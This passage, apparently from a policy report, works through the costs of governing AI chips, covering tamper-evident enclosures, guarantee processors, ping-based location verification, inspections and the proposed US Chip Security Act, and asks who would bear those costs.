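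An agreement could instead let owners open the enclosure while an inspector watches. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, renting out an NVL72 at on-demand prices brings in much more in a year than the rack costs. An owner whose rack sat idle for a day waiting for an inspector would therefore lose at least $8,200 in rent. Four such delays would cost about $33,000, or 1.1% of the rack's price, not including the inspector's pay. Smaller enclosures would keep most of the rack running during a repair, but the owner would have to buy more of them.

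Some tamper protections make repairs slower still. O'Gara and colleagues suggest designing components to check each other's identity and not operate with an unfamiliar part. This prevents smugglers from rebuilding GPUs from salvaged parts, but somebody would also need to authorise the new component in a repaired machine.

### False alarms and inspections

False alarms could be expensive if the enclosure destroys the GPU. Suppose each GPU has its own enclosure and a false alarm occurs once per 1,000 GPU-years. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose 100 a year, worth about $4.2 million at the rack's price per GPU, or $42 per GPU in the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that false alerts could interrupt training. With a tamper-evident enclosure, a false alarm would lead only to an inspection.

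Tamper-evident enclosures work only if somebody inspects them. If an owner has tampered with 1% of the enclosures, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. At half an hour each and an assumed $200 an hour, the checks would cost $30,000. That is 30 cents per GPU for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, but $30 per GPU for a cluster of 1,000.

Half an hour may be too short for a careful check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment that accuses three people linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to test that equipment works and to examine the labels for tampering. An enclosure that hides the chips would make these checks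 harder, so inspectors would probably have to rely on the seal and a signed reply from each chip.

### What the engineering would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate the person-years of work needed for each project in their proposed programme. The table converts these estimates to dollars at an assumed $400,000 per person-year.

| Work | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting tamper-evident enclosures to AI hardware | 2–10 | $0.8–4 million |
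| Assessing existing network cards | 2–4 | $0.8–1.6 million |
| Designing an open-source guarantee processor | 10–40 | $4–16 million |
| Software that records and checks the GPU's operations | About 24 | $9.6 million |
| Software that tests the records against the rules | 4–14 or more | $1.6–5.6 million |
| Total | 42–92 or more | $17–37 million |

On these assumptions, a $10 million programme could not finish all the projects. The total also excludes the work of combining the results and fitting them to current AI hardware, which Petrie and Aarne consider the main uncertainty. Test chips and security testing by outside teams would use up more of the $100 million.

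A demonstration would be much cheaper. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a test version of their network device in a few months, and that the parts would cost much less than the engineers' time. At the same rate, four engineers working for six months would cost $800,000.

The engineering also depends on whether the feature goes into firmware, a planned chip or separate hardware:

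| Route | Design and testing | Masks | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing chips | Code for each chip generation | None | Tests of the updated firmware |
| Circuits in a planned chip | Circuit design, simulation and attacks on test chips | None beyond the chip's own if the design is ready in time | Tests of the new circuits |
| Add-on hardware | A processor, an enclosure and connections for each server design | None with an FPGA, a full set for a custom chip | Tests of the processor and the enclosure |

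Implementing a mechanism in firmware avoids the cost of parts and masks but relies on the chip's existing security. An outside group could write the code, but most chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. If the work took 20 person-years, it would cost $8 million, or $4 per chip for the high-volume maker and $400 for the low-volume one. Location checks are the simplest firmware proposal and would need less work than a licensing system.

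**Circuits in a planned chip.** A maker that plans ahead can include the new circuits in masks it has to buy anyway. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* advises buyers to agree on security features with chipmakers before tapeout, when the maker sends the finished design to the factory. A mistake found after tapeout may require new masks. Assuming a full set costs $30 million, replacing it would add $15 per chip for the high-volume maker and $1,500 for the low-volume one.

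Verification (checking that a design does what its makers intend) matters more for circuits than for firmware because nobody can change a circuit after manufacture. People who distrust a guarantee processor's maker must also be able to trust the processor. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique could give enough assurance against a highly capable attacker who had tampered with a chip's design or manufacture. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing their open-source design with scans of randomly chosen chips, which would add to the cost of testing.

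A late launch could cost more than all this engineering. An NVL72 that earns at least $3 million a year brings in about $3,500 per GPU each month, many times the high-volume maker's cost per chip in the first table. Buyers would lose less than that if a new chip came out a month late, since they could keep using older ones, but the gap is large enough that a vendor might refuse to delay a chip for a governance feature.

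An FPGA needs no custom masks, so it suits small production runs. A custom chip has a high one-off development cost but a lower cost per unit. If a custom guarantee processor cost $50 million to develop and $50 per unit to make, it would become cheaper than a $4,000 FPGA after about 12,700 units. Each server design would also need its own mounting, cooling and connections for the add-on hardware.

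Certification could cover the guarantee processor, the enclosure or both. Petrie and Aarne suggest a process similar to FIPS 140, and O'Gara and colleagues want a version tailored to AI hardware, so someone would first have to write the standard. If certification cost $1 million per design, it would add 50 cents per chip for the high-volume maker and $50 per chip for the low-volume maker.

### Built-in or add-on hardware

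Building in a guarantee processor instead of adding one on saves high-volume makers much more than low-volume makers. The table assumes $20 million of engineering for either version, $8 of silicon for a built-in circuit, and one $4,000 FPGA per four GPUs for the add-on. It excludes the cost of the enclosure, which either version might need.

| Guarantee processor | High-volume maker, per chip | Low-volume maker, per chip |
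|---|---|---|
| Built in | $18 | $1,008 |
| Add-on | $1,010 | $2,000 |

The add-on costs 56 times as much as the built-in version for the high-volume maker, but only twice as much for the low-volume maker. The built-in version would cost more if it displaced computing circuits that buyers value.

Built-in hardware cannot help with chips already installed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with integrated governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier development. Baker and colleagues warn that chips with weak security may need replacing if an agreement relies on built-in features. Replacing a million GPUs at the NVL72's price would cost about $42 billion. Adding parts to them instead would cost $1 billion at $1,000 per GPU, plus roughly $114 million in lost rent if each rack were out of service for a day.

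Scher and Thiergart think one version of the guarantee processor could be ready for retrofitting after less than two years of design and testing. Baker and colleagues agree that add-on devices could monitor chips with poor built-in security, but they say the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. They also list tamper-proof server enclosures among the parts that still need development. The price of a cheap network tap is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the most secure add-on.

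Installers also have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Owners who hide their chips would not volunteer for a retrofit, and searching for those chips could cost far more than the parts.

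Governments can also check on exported chips without new hardware, by paying for access and staff. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten ways to do this that could be in place within about a year, including inspections, video tours and document checks. They call on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. A government that needed checks soon might start with these methods and require built-in hardware only in later chips, where the parts would cost least.

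## Location verification as a costed case

Location verification needs no new silicon on recent GPUs and no enclosure, so almost all of its cost is off-chip, in servers, software and staff. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that cost at under $1 million over several years, while CSET later called it "non-trivial". They differ largely because they counted different amounts of the enforcement system.

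### From a reply time to a distance

In ping-based location verification, a landmark server times how long a chip takes to return a signed random number, and checks that the signature belongs to a known chip. The greatest possible distance to the chip is

*D* = *v* × *t* / 2,

where *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. Network delays only make *t* longer, so the landmark can ask several times and keep the shortest reply. The chip does not need an accurate clock, because the landmark does the timing.

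IAPS worked through an example with a landmark in Osaka, using real network delays and the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The last column repeats the calculation with the speed of light in a vacuum.

| Where the chip is | Round trip to Osaka | Greatest distance at fibre speed | Greatest distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
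| Shanghai | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | 7,270 km |

If signals travel at fibre speed, the Osaka landmark can show that the Tokyo chip is outside China, because the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka and China lies just beyond that distance. It cannot rule out China for the Shanghai chip, so an official would have to find out where that chip is.

Assuming that signals travel at fibre speed leaves a loophole, because radio and laser links are faster. Using the speed of light closes it, but the circle for the Tokyo chip then reaches Shanghai, which is about 1,370 kilometres from Osaka. IAPS ran some experiments with real ping times and thinks this stricter rule might fail to clear legitimate chips in more than half of cases. More landmark servers would help. If a server in Tokyo got its reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 300 kilometres of it, even at the speed of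 light. The number of servers needed therefore depends on how strict the test is.

An owner can delay a chip's replies but cannot make them arrive sooner than the signal's maximum speed allows. Delays enlarge the circle within which the chip could be, and AI Frontiers points out that a circle covering much of the globe would look suspicious. It is harder to verify which side of a border a chip is on. A chip in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is only about 100 kilometres from Gdansk in Poland, so a small delay would make either place plausible. IAPS suggests surrounding such areas with landmarks, but expects this to raise the cost significantly.

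GPS would be far more precise, but researchers have faked its signals with equipment costing about $200. Its signals are also weak inside data centres.

### The work on the chip

Answering pings takes almost no computing time. If a chip answers five landmarks every hour and needs 10 milliseconds for each signature, it spends 1.2 seconds a day signing, or 0.0014% of its time. The loss should be even smaller in practice, because a separate security processor on the GPU can sign while the arithmetic units keep working. Total signing time would have to be about 700 times longer for the loss to reach 1%.

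The chip's reply time matters much more than the total work. In the fibre calculation, each millisecond between receiving the number and returning it adds 100 kilometres to the greatest possible distance. A 10-millisecond signature would add 1,000 kilometres, which is enough to spoil the result for Tokyo. A full attestation would be useless for timing, because the 1.16 seconds that Schambach and colleagues measured would add 116,000 kilometres, nearly three times the Earth's circumference.

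One solution is to do the slow cryptography first and time only a short reply, which the chip computes with a temporary key. This takes engineers' time rather than GPU time, because they have to write and test the firmware for each generation of chips. IAPS thinks the security modules in existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably run such firmware, provided each chip has its own secret key.

The load on the landmarks would also be light. If 10 million chips each answered five landmarks an hour, the whole network would receive about 14,000 replies per second. With 100 servers, each would receive about 140 replies per second, which an ordinary server can check easily. The number of servers needed depends on geography and hardly changes as chips are added.

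### What the early estimate covers

IAPS based its estimate on the narrower task of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would probably need only several landmark servers each. East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe would need more because they are close to China or Russia. IAPS expected several dozen servers at most.

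IAPS gives prices only for the servers, and it calls those prices extremely tentative. Each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. For 36 servers over three years, the total is $270,000 to $810,000. For 50 servers, the upper figure is $1.1 million, which alone exceeds the headline estimate.

That leaves little money for anything else. IAPS describes the chip firmware, the landmark software and the secure handling of keys, but does not price them separately. It also does not specify who would run the checks, and it treats a registry of each chip's expected location as an addition to the system. The estimate includes no investigators or inspections. It is reasonable for a small network that can show that a chip is probably not in China, if the chipmaker's firmware work turns out to be cheap.

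Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later, much higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 new servers near the world's major data centres at roughly $25,000 each per year. Even the lower total is more than ten times the cost of running 36 of the earlier servers. The firmware update would add under $1 million and take perhaps six months. Others cited in the article expect a longer timeline because major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, but a firmware update would not need such a change.

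### Pricing the whole system

CSET considered what a government would need to catch smugglers. It judged several methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections passed. Video inspections, inspections by mail and inventory software fell short on security.

CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up its leads. A single body would keep track of where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. That body could be the chip designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CSET also wants an independent operator, certified by BIS, to run the landmarks and the servers that collect their reports, because a chipmaker running them would have a conflict of interest.

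Keeping the records up to date could take a lot of work. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports, from an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET study, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. A ping can show that a chip is probably in Malaysia, but an official can't call that a violation without knowing that the chip should be in Japan.

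Some of the staff costs can be estimated from IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, which proposes that private companies compete to audit exported chips under BIS supervision. IAPS estimates, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees would need two to five months to start the programme and that running it would take 6 to 14 employees. It estimates that every million chips would require about 70 inspections a month, costing $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase value. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection.

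The table combines these figures for a fleet of a million chips, assuming that each government employee costs $250,000 a year.

| Part of the system | One-off cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Under $1 million | Not estimated |
| 100 to 500 landmark servers | Included in the yearly figure | $2.5–12.5 million |
| BIS staff | $0.1–0.3 million | $1.5–3.5 million |
| Inspections | None | $2.5 million |
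| Total | Up to about $1.3 million | $6.5–18.5 million |

Over three years, the total would be about $20 million to $57 million, compared with under $1 million in the early estimate. This range is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the staff and inspection figures come from estimates for a different programme, and a ping system might need fewer routine visits. It also omits the registry, the reporting servers and the work of tracing smuggled chips.

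Hardly any of the cost of location verification comes from work on the GPU. The chip signs a few numbers an hour, but the system also needs servers on several continents and staff to act on the results. A mechanism can therefore barely affect a chip's speed and still cost tens of millions of dollars to operate.

Tracing smuggled chips may be the largest omission. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. US inspectors cannot simply visit a data centre in Shanghai, so investigators would have to work backwards through the resellers to find out who diverted the chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that pings give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so somebody would also have to work out whether a chip that doesn't reply is in a crate, broken or in the wrong country.

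### Pings and inspections as chip numbers grow

The cost of a ping network barely depends on the number of chips, but inspection costs grow with it. The next table uses the IAPS figures and assumes that inspection costs rise in proportion to the number of chips.

| Chips to check | Landmark servers, per year | Inspections, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2.5–12.5 million | $0.25 million |
| 1 million | $2.5–12.5 million | $2.5 million |
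| 10 million | $2.5–12.5 million | $25 million |

On these numbers, inspections cost less than the servers for a small fleet, but the servers become cheaper somewhere between 1 million and 5 million chips. CSET's conclusion is more favourable to pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

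The table compares only spending, while CSET compared spending per diverted chip that each method would be expected to find. A ping system can check every connected chip many times a day, whereas the inspection budget for a million chips pays for about 840 visits a year. Inspectors could visit nearly every group of chips once if the chips sat in groups of 1,200, but only about 8% of the groups if they sat in groups of 100. Someone could also move a group the day after a visit.

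Pings cannot fully replace inspections. They can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. They also cannot show who is using a chip over the internet, and they do not work if the data centre is offline. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using pings as the first check and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an owner could stage the tour or fake the footage with AI.

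Combining the methods makes the choice of landmarks more important. If strict timing rules and too few landmarks left 500,000 of one million legitimate chips uncleared, officials would have to check those chips another way. Extra landmarks at $25,000 a year could easily cost less than the visits they avoid, so choosing the cheapest landmark network may not minimize the total cost of verification.

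### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips but does not prescribe a single method. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Senator Tom Cotton's original bill covered chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, which include advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

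Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the chip has been illegally diverted. The duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, so it seems the first rules could not depend on new circuits or enclosures.

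A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and it need not be on the chip. Periodic audits at the buyer's site also count. Newsroom America lists the options as facility inspections, location pings and company attestations, which are statements by a business rather than signed reports from a chip. Rehman reads the text as requiring only one of about four methods, chosen by the Commerce Department. CAIS Action Fund presents the audit option as a way to accommodate offline data centres.

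The cost of the Act therefore depends heavily on how the Commerce Department uses this freedom. Company attestations would need little equipment but would do little to catch a smuggler who lies. Audits would cost little at first and more as exports grew. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits might be predictable, giving owners time to move chips before inspectors arrived. Surprise visits would be more effective but harder to schedule.

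CSET recommends letting companies choose among suitable methods during a trial period, after which BIS could require a single one. Giving companies this choice could produce better systems, but it could also duplicate fixed costs. If three chipmakers each built a network of 100 to 500 landmarks, the servers would cost $7.5 million to $37.5 million a year in total, although one shared network could serve all three.

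The Act had not become law by early December 2026. It was still a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence act, whose final text Rehman expected that month. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed including a group of bills restricting chip sales to China in the same package, but it does not name the bills.

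### What Nvidia's fleet software leaves to build

Nvidia has already built part of a location system. Its Fleet Intelligence service uses server data and communication delays to judge whether GPUs are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free to them.

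Voltgrid News reports that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, a figure cited by Koopmanschap and Barten that includes chips from makers other than Nvidia. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse.

Extending the service to older chips would take more work. Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation that supports only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, according to Voltgrid News. Hopper GPUs can also sign attestation reports, as Schambach and colleagues showed in their H200 test, so the limit may come from the service rather than the hardware. Other manufacturers would need their own firmware, and somebody would have to make the results compatible.

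The service also lacks the independence that CSET wants. Customers run Nvidia's software themselves and can use the results in a BIS audit. Nvidia has not said whether BIS would receive the data at other times. A government system would still need landmarks that neither the seller nor the owner controls, a record of where each chip is supposed to be, and staff to investigate when a chip appears to be somewhere else.

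## Who would pay

The party legally required to pay for a governance mechanism may not bear the economic burden, which falls on whoever is worse off once prices have adjusted. If a rule requires Nvidia to add $250 of parts to each GPU and Nvidia raises its price by $250, Nvidia bears the legal burden but its customers bear the economic one.

US lawmakers have not even settled who would be legally responsible. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a security mechanism, but the Commerce Secretary would still have to clarify which "categories of persons" must comply. The amendment would exempt companies that only manufacture other firms' designs. The duty would probably fall on designers such as Nvidia, exporters, or both.

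### Who pays first

| Cost | First payer | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, die area and parts | Chip designer | Chip buyers and AI users, or the designer's shareholders |
| Add-on hardware for installed chips | Chip owner | The owner's customers, or taxpayers if a government reimburses the owner |
| Slowdown | AI developer or cloud company | AI users, or the owners of the slowed chips |
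| Landmark servers and inspections | Regulator, treaty body or chip designer | Taxpayers or chip buyers |
| Paperwork | Exporters, resellers and buyers | Chip buyers |

The contract determines who initially pays for a slowdown. A developer who rents GPUs by the hour pays for the extra hours. At a 12% throughput loss, a 100-hour job takes about 114 hours, and the cloud company collects 14% more rent. A company that runs its own GPUs and charges by the token bears the cost itself, because its machines produce fewer tokens to sell.

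Chip designers may also pay for checks that a regulator would otherwise carry out. Martin reports that Nvidia will keep checking at customers' sites that its products are where they are permitted to be. Resellers and their customers spend time on compliance too. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that new US licence rules put properly vetted customers in Malaysia through "an entirely new layer of compliance".

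### When a vendor passes a cost on

Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that a seller adds to its price. It depends on how easily buyers can buy elsewhere or do without, and on whether sellers can change their output. The table shows what standard economic theory predicts for a $250 charge on every chip.

| Market | Change in price | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar makers that can all expand production at a constant cost | Up $250 | Buyers |
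| One dominant maker with spare capacity | Up $125 in a simple model | Both |
| Fixed supply, sold at the highest price that clears the market | None | Vendor |
| Fixed supply, sold below that price | Whatever the vendor chooses | Depends on the vendor |

The $125 comes from a model in which sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. If a chip costs *c* to make and nobody would buy it above a price of *a*, the maker earns the most by charging

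*p* = (*a* + *c*)/2.

Adding $250 to *c* raises the maker's most profitable price by $125. The maker absorbs the other $125 per chip and also sells fewer chips, so it loses somewhat more than the amount it absorbs.

Nvidia's position in late 2026 looks most like the last row of the table. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report by The Information that demand still exceeds supply and that Nvidia wants to see neoclouds' customer lists before it allocates chips to them. A vendor that has to ration its product could probably charge more for it, so Nvidia could raise its price by $250 with or without a governance rule. A rule might only give it an occasion to do so.

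Buyers' spending plans also suggest they would tolerate a small price rise. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) put expected capital spending by the five largest cloud companies at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Companies that plan to spend 60% more are unlikely to cancel many orders over a 0.8% increase in the price of a $30,000 chip.

Nvidia could also afford to absorb the charge. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product) of 74.8%. If that margin applies to a $30,000 chip, the chip brings in about $22,400 more than it costs to make. Absorbing a $250 charge would lower the margin on that chip to 74.0%, and the $1,010 estimated earlier for an add-on guarantee processor would lower it to 71.4%.

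Nvidia's response to a recent rise in costs is partial evidence of how it would handle the cost of on-chip governance mechanisms. fnnews (2026) reports that, during a surge in memory prices, Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall from 75% to 71–72% by the quarter ending in January 2027, and then settle at 72–73%. Moriarty (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*, describes Nvidia as having absorbed cost increases.

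A falling margin is weak evidence that the seller absorbed a cost, though. A product that sells for $100 and costs $25 to make has a gross margin of 75%. If the cost rises by $2.50 and the price stays the same, the margin falls to 72.5%. The margin also falls to 72.5% if the cost rises by $3.45 and the seller adds all of it to the price, even though the gross profit is still $75. To find out which happened, an outsider would need Nvidia's prices and costs for each product.

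One-off engineering costs, unlike the cost of parts, don't change the most profitable price for a chip, because selling one more chip doesn't add to them. Nvidia's operating income was $77.5 billion in the same quarter, or about $100 million every three hours. The top of Petrie and Aarne's cost range for a guarantee processor and enclosure is also $100 million. A smaller company facing the same cost might not make the chip at all.

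### A cluster of 100,000 GPUs

For most large clusters, lost computing would cost more than governance hardware. At the $3 million per rack given earlier, the NVL72 racks for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs cost about $4.2 billion, or $41,700 per GPU. The table shows the cost of buying enough extra GPUs to offset three levels of throughput loss. The three levels roughly match confidential computing results for well-adapted serving (3%), pretraining on one server (12%) and less favourable setups (30%).

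| Throughput loss | Extra GPUs needed | Cost of extra GPUs | Cost per original GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,093 | $129 million | $1,290 |
| 12% | 13,636 | $568 million | $5,680 |
| 30% | 42,857 | $1.8 billion | $17,860 |

These costs are minimums, because they exclude the buildings, power and networking for the extra GPUs.

A hardware charge of *h* on a GPU with price *P* costs the same as a throughput loss of

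*x* = *h*/(*P* + *h*).

The next table applies this formula to some of the hardware estimates from earlier sections.

| Hardware charge per GPU | What it pays for | Throughput loss with the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| $18 | Built-in guarantee processor, high-volume maker | 0.04% |
| $250 | $200 of parts and a $100 million programme, high-volume maker | 0.6% |
| $1,010 | Add-on guarantee processor, high-volume maker | 2.4% |
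| $5,200 | $200 of parts and a $100 million programme, low-volume maker | 11% |

A 3% slowdown would cost the owner more than any of the high-volume maker's hardware, and a 12% slowdown would cost more than the $5,200 charge. A buyer would therefore save money by paying $1,010 for hardware that doesn't slow the GPU instead of using free software that slows it by 3%. If the hardware slowed the GPU by 1%, its total cost would rise to about $1,430, slightly more than the cost of the software's slowdown.

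Expensive add-on hardware makes more sense on more expensive GPUs, because the cost of a performance loss rises with the GPU's price. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, a 3% loss costs about $770 per GPU, which is still less than the $1,010 add-on.

Which option costs less also depends on how many GPUs use the feature. Every buyer pays for built-in hardware, but only those who switch a feature on lose speed. If a rule slowed 10% of the cluster's GPUs by 12%, the cost would average $568 per GPU across all 100,000. The $1,010 add-on would cost less than the slowdown only if the rule covered more than about 18% of the cluster.

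During a shortage, an owner may be unable to buy extra GPUs and would have to sell less computing. At on-demand prices, a rack earns at least its purchase price in rent each year. Losing 3% of that rent would cost at least $1,250 per GPU every year, or $5,000 over four years if rents did not fall. Buying extra GPUs to make up for the same loss would cost $1,290 once, plus running costs.

But a shortage also makes it easier for owners to pass the cost of a slowdown on to their customers. If a rule slowed every GPU in the world by 3%, there would be less computing for sale, its price would rise, and AI users would pay at least part of the cost. If the rule slowed only some owners' GPUs, those owners could pass on much less, because they would have to compete with owners whose GPUs still ran at full speed.

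### Cloud price premiums

A cloud company may charge more for a confidential GPU machine than for an ordinary one, but this premium leaves out the cost of lost throughput. Suppose an ordinary machine rents for $4 an hour and a confidential one with the same GPU for $4.40, and that confidential computing reduces throughput by 5%. The premium is 10%, but the customer pays 16% more per token because each hour produces fewer tokens. If both machines rented for $4, the customer would still pay 5% more per token.

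The premium is an equally poor measure of the cloud company's costs. Both machines can use the same GPU, and a customer who rents by the hour already pays for the slowdown. The cloud company has to set up and support the confidential service, but it can also charge more because some customers need it and few competitors offer it. Chrapek and colleagues name healthcare and finance as sectors where security concerns have slowed the use of language models, so customers there might pay well above cost.

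Chrapek and colleagues found that running a model in a TEE on a CPU can be more cost-efficient than running it on an H100 with confidential computing enabled. That result depends on the machines' prices as well as their speeds, so a change in prices could reverse it even if the overhead stayed the same.

A rule requiring CC mode everywhere would probably reduce the premium, though it would not remove the slowdown. Every cloud company would have to offer confidential machines, so none could charge extra for having them.

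Nvidia charges nothing for Fleet Intelligence, but its engineers have to maintain the service and customers have to install it. Nvidia can recover its own costs through GPU prices.

### The official estimate for the Chip Security Act

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would cost the US government only $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The money would pay for the equivalent of 10 full-time employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 a year each. They would finalise the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress.

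The estimate does not list landmark servers or inspections. In the earlier costing of a location system for a million chips, those two items came to $5–15 million a year. If the Commerce Department chose such a system, companies would have to pay for it or Congress would have to provide more money. Congress would also have to approve the $12 million separately, because the Act does not provide the funds.

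The estimate is even less informative about private costs. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, CBO has to report when a bill's mandates would impose large costs on companies. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence, and nobody is entitled to one, so CBO treats a chip security mechanism as a condition of the licence, not as a mandate. The figure of under $214 million a year given earlier covers only information requests to companies that do not need a licence. An exporter could spend far more than that on security mechanisms without contradicting CBO's estimate.

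Neither the official estimate nor the bill implies a cost like the 12% slowdown in the cluster example. Huizenga's version says it does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Costs like that slowdown are more likely to come from a treaty or a rule on large training runs.

Companies may soon have to plan for the Act's costs. Tim Scott backed adding the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and his was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

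### Mandates, fees and subsidies

A government can require a mechanism and leave companies to pay for it. Huizenga's version does this, and authorises no money to reimburse them. However, it directs the Commerce Secretary to develop "incentives" for adopting chip security mechanisms, and it calls for recommendations on loosening export controls for chips that include them.

Access to export markets could be worth much more to a company than a subsidy. rebuilding.tech reports that BIS has already made one type of export authorisation depend on the applicant's ability to show that chips have stayed in the approved country. Rudometkin told Martin that International Computer Concepts would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. A seller that earns thousands of dollars on each chip has good reason to spend tens of dollars on a location check that lets it make the sale.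 This incentive applies only to companies that want to export and would not persuade a developer to accept a slower training run at home.

With a user fee, the government runs the system and charges the companies it regulates. Funding the location system costed earlier would take a fee of $6.50 to $18.50 per chip per year, spread over a million chips. A fee per chip would be simple to collect, but exporters with reliable customers would help pay for checks on riskier ones. Charging each exporter for its own inspections would avoid that but cause more disputes over who counts as risky.

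CSET describes a controversial deal in which Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales in China. On a $30,000 chip, that is $4,500, at least 240 times the yearly fee for the location system. The payment was a condition of access to the Chinese market and was not meant to cover the cost of checks, so it is not a true user fee, but it does show that chipmakers will accept a large charge in return for permission to sell.

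A subsidy moves the cost to taxpayers. The CHIPS for America Fund, which Congress created to expand US semiconductor manufacturing, received $52.7 billion, according to CRFB's *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion*. A $100 million programme to develop a guarantee processor would cost 0.2% of that. Compensating owners for lost computing would cost far more. Nvidia says Amazon's cloud business is deploying another 2 million Nvidia GPUs. If a rule slowed all of them by 12%, replacing the lost computing would cost about $11 billion at the rack price used above.

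Subsidies do the most good where a company would not otherwise do the work. Nvidia can easily pay for its own firmware, so a grant might only add to its profits. An open-source guarantee processor that any chipmaker could use is a better candidate for a subsidy, because no single company could keep all the benefit of developing it.

### The wiretap precedent

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required US telephone carriers to build their networks so that police could carry out authorised wiretaps, and it split the cost by the age of the equipment. It authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment installed by 1 January 1995. Carriers generally had to pay for the capability in newer equipment, unless the Federal Communications Commission found that compliance was not reasonably achievable. The FBI spent much of the money on software licences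 from the makers of telephone switches, so many carriers could install the software without buying it.

The same split would suit AI chips. Vendors can add a mechanism to a future chip cheaply and include the cost in its price. Owners of existing chips bought them before the rule existed, and retrofitting is more expensive. The parts for a million GPUs, estimated earlier at $1 billion, would cost twice the wiretap fund, before adjusting for inflation. A government could also follow the FBI's approach and pay each chipmaker once for a firmware update instead of reimbursing thousands of owners.

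The wiretap law also shows the risk of promising to pay for retrofits. If the government declined a carrier's request to pay for modifying old equipment, that equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. A similar rule for AI chips could leave older GPUs unchecked for years if Congress provided too little money. Without such a rule, owners might have to pay for retrofits themselves, which would give some of them a reason to hide their chips.

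### Sharing costs under a treaty

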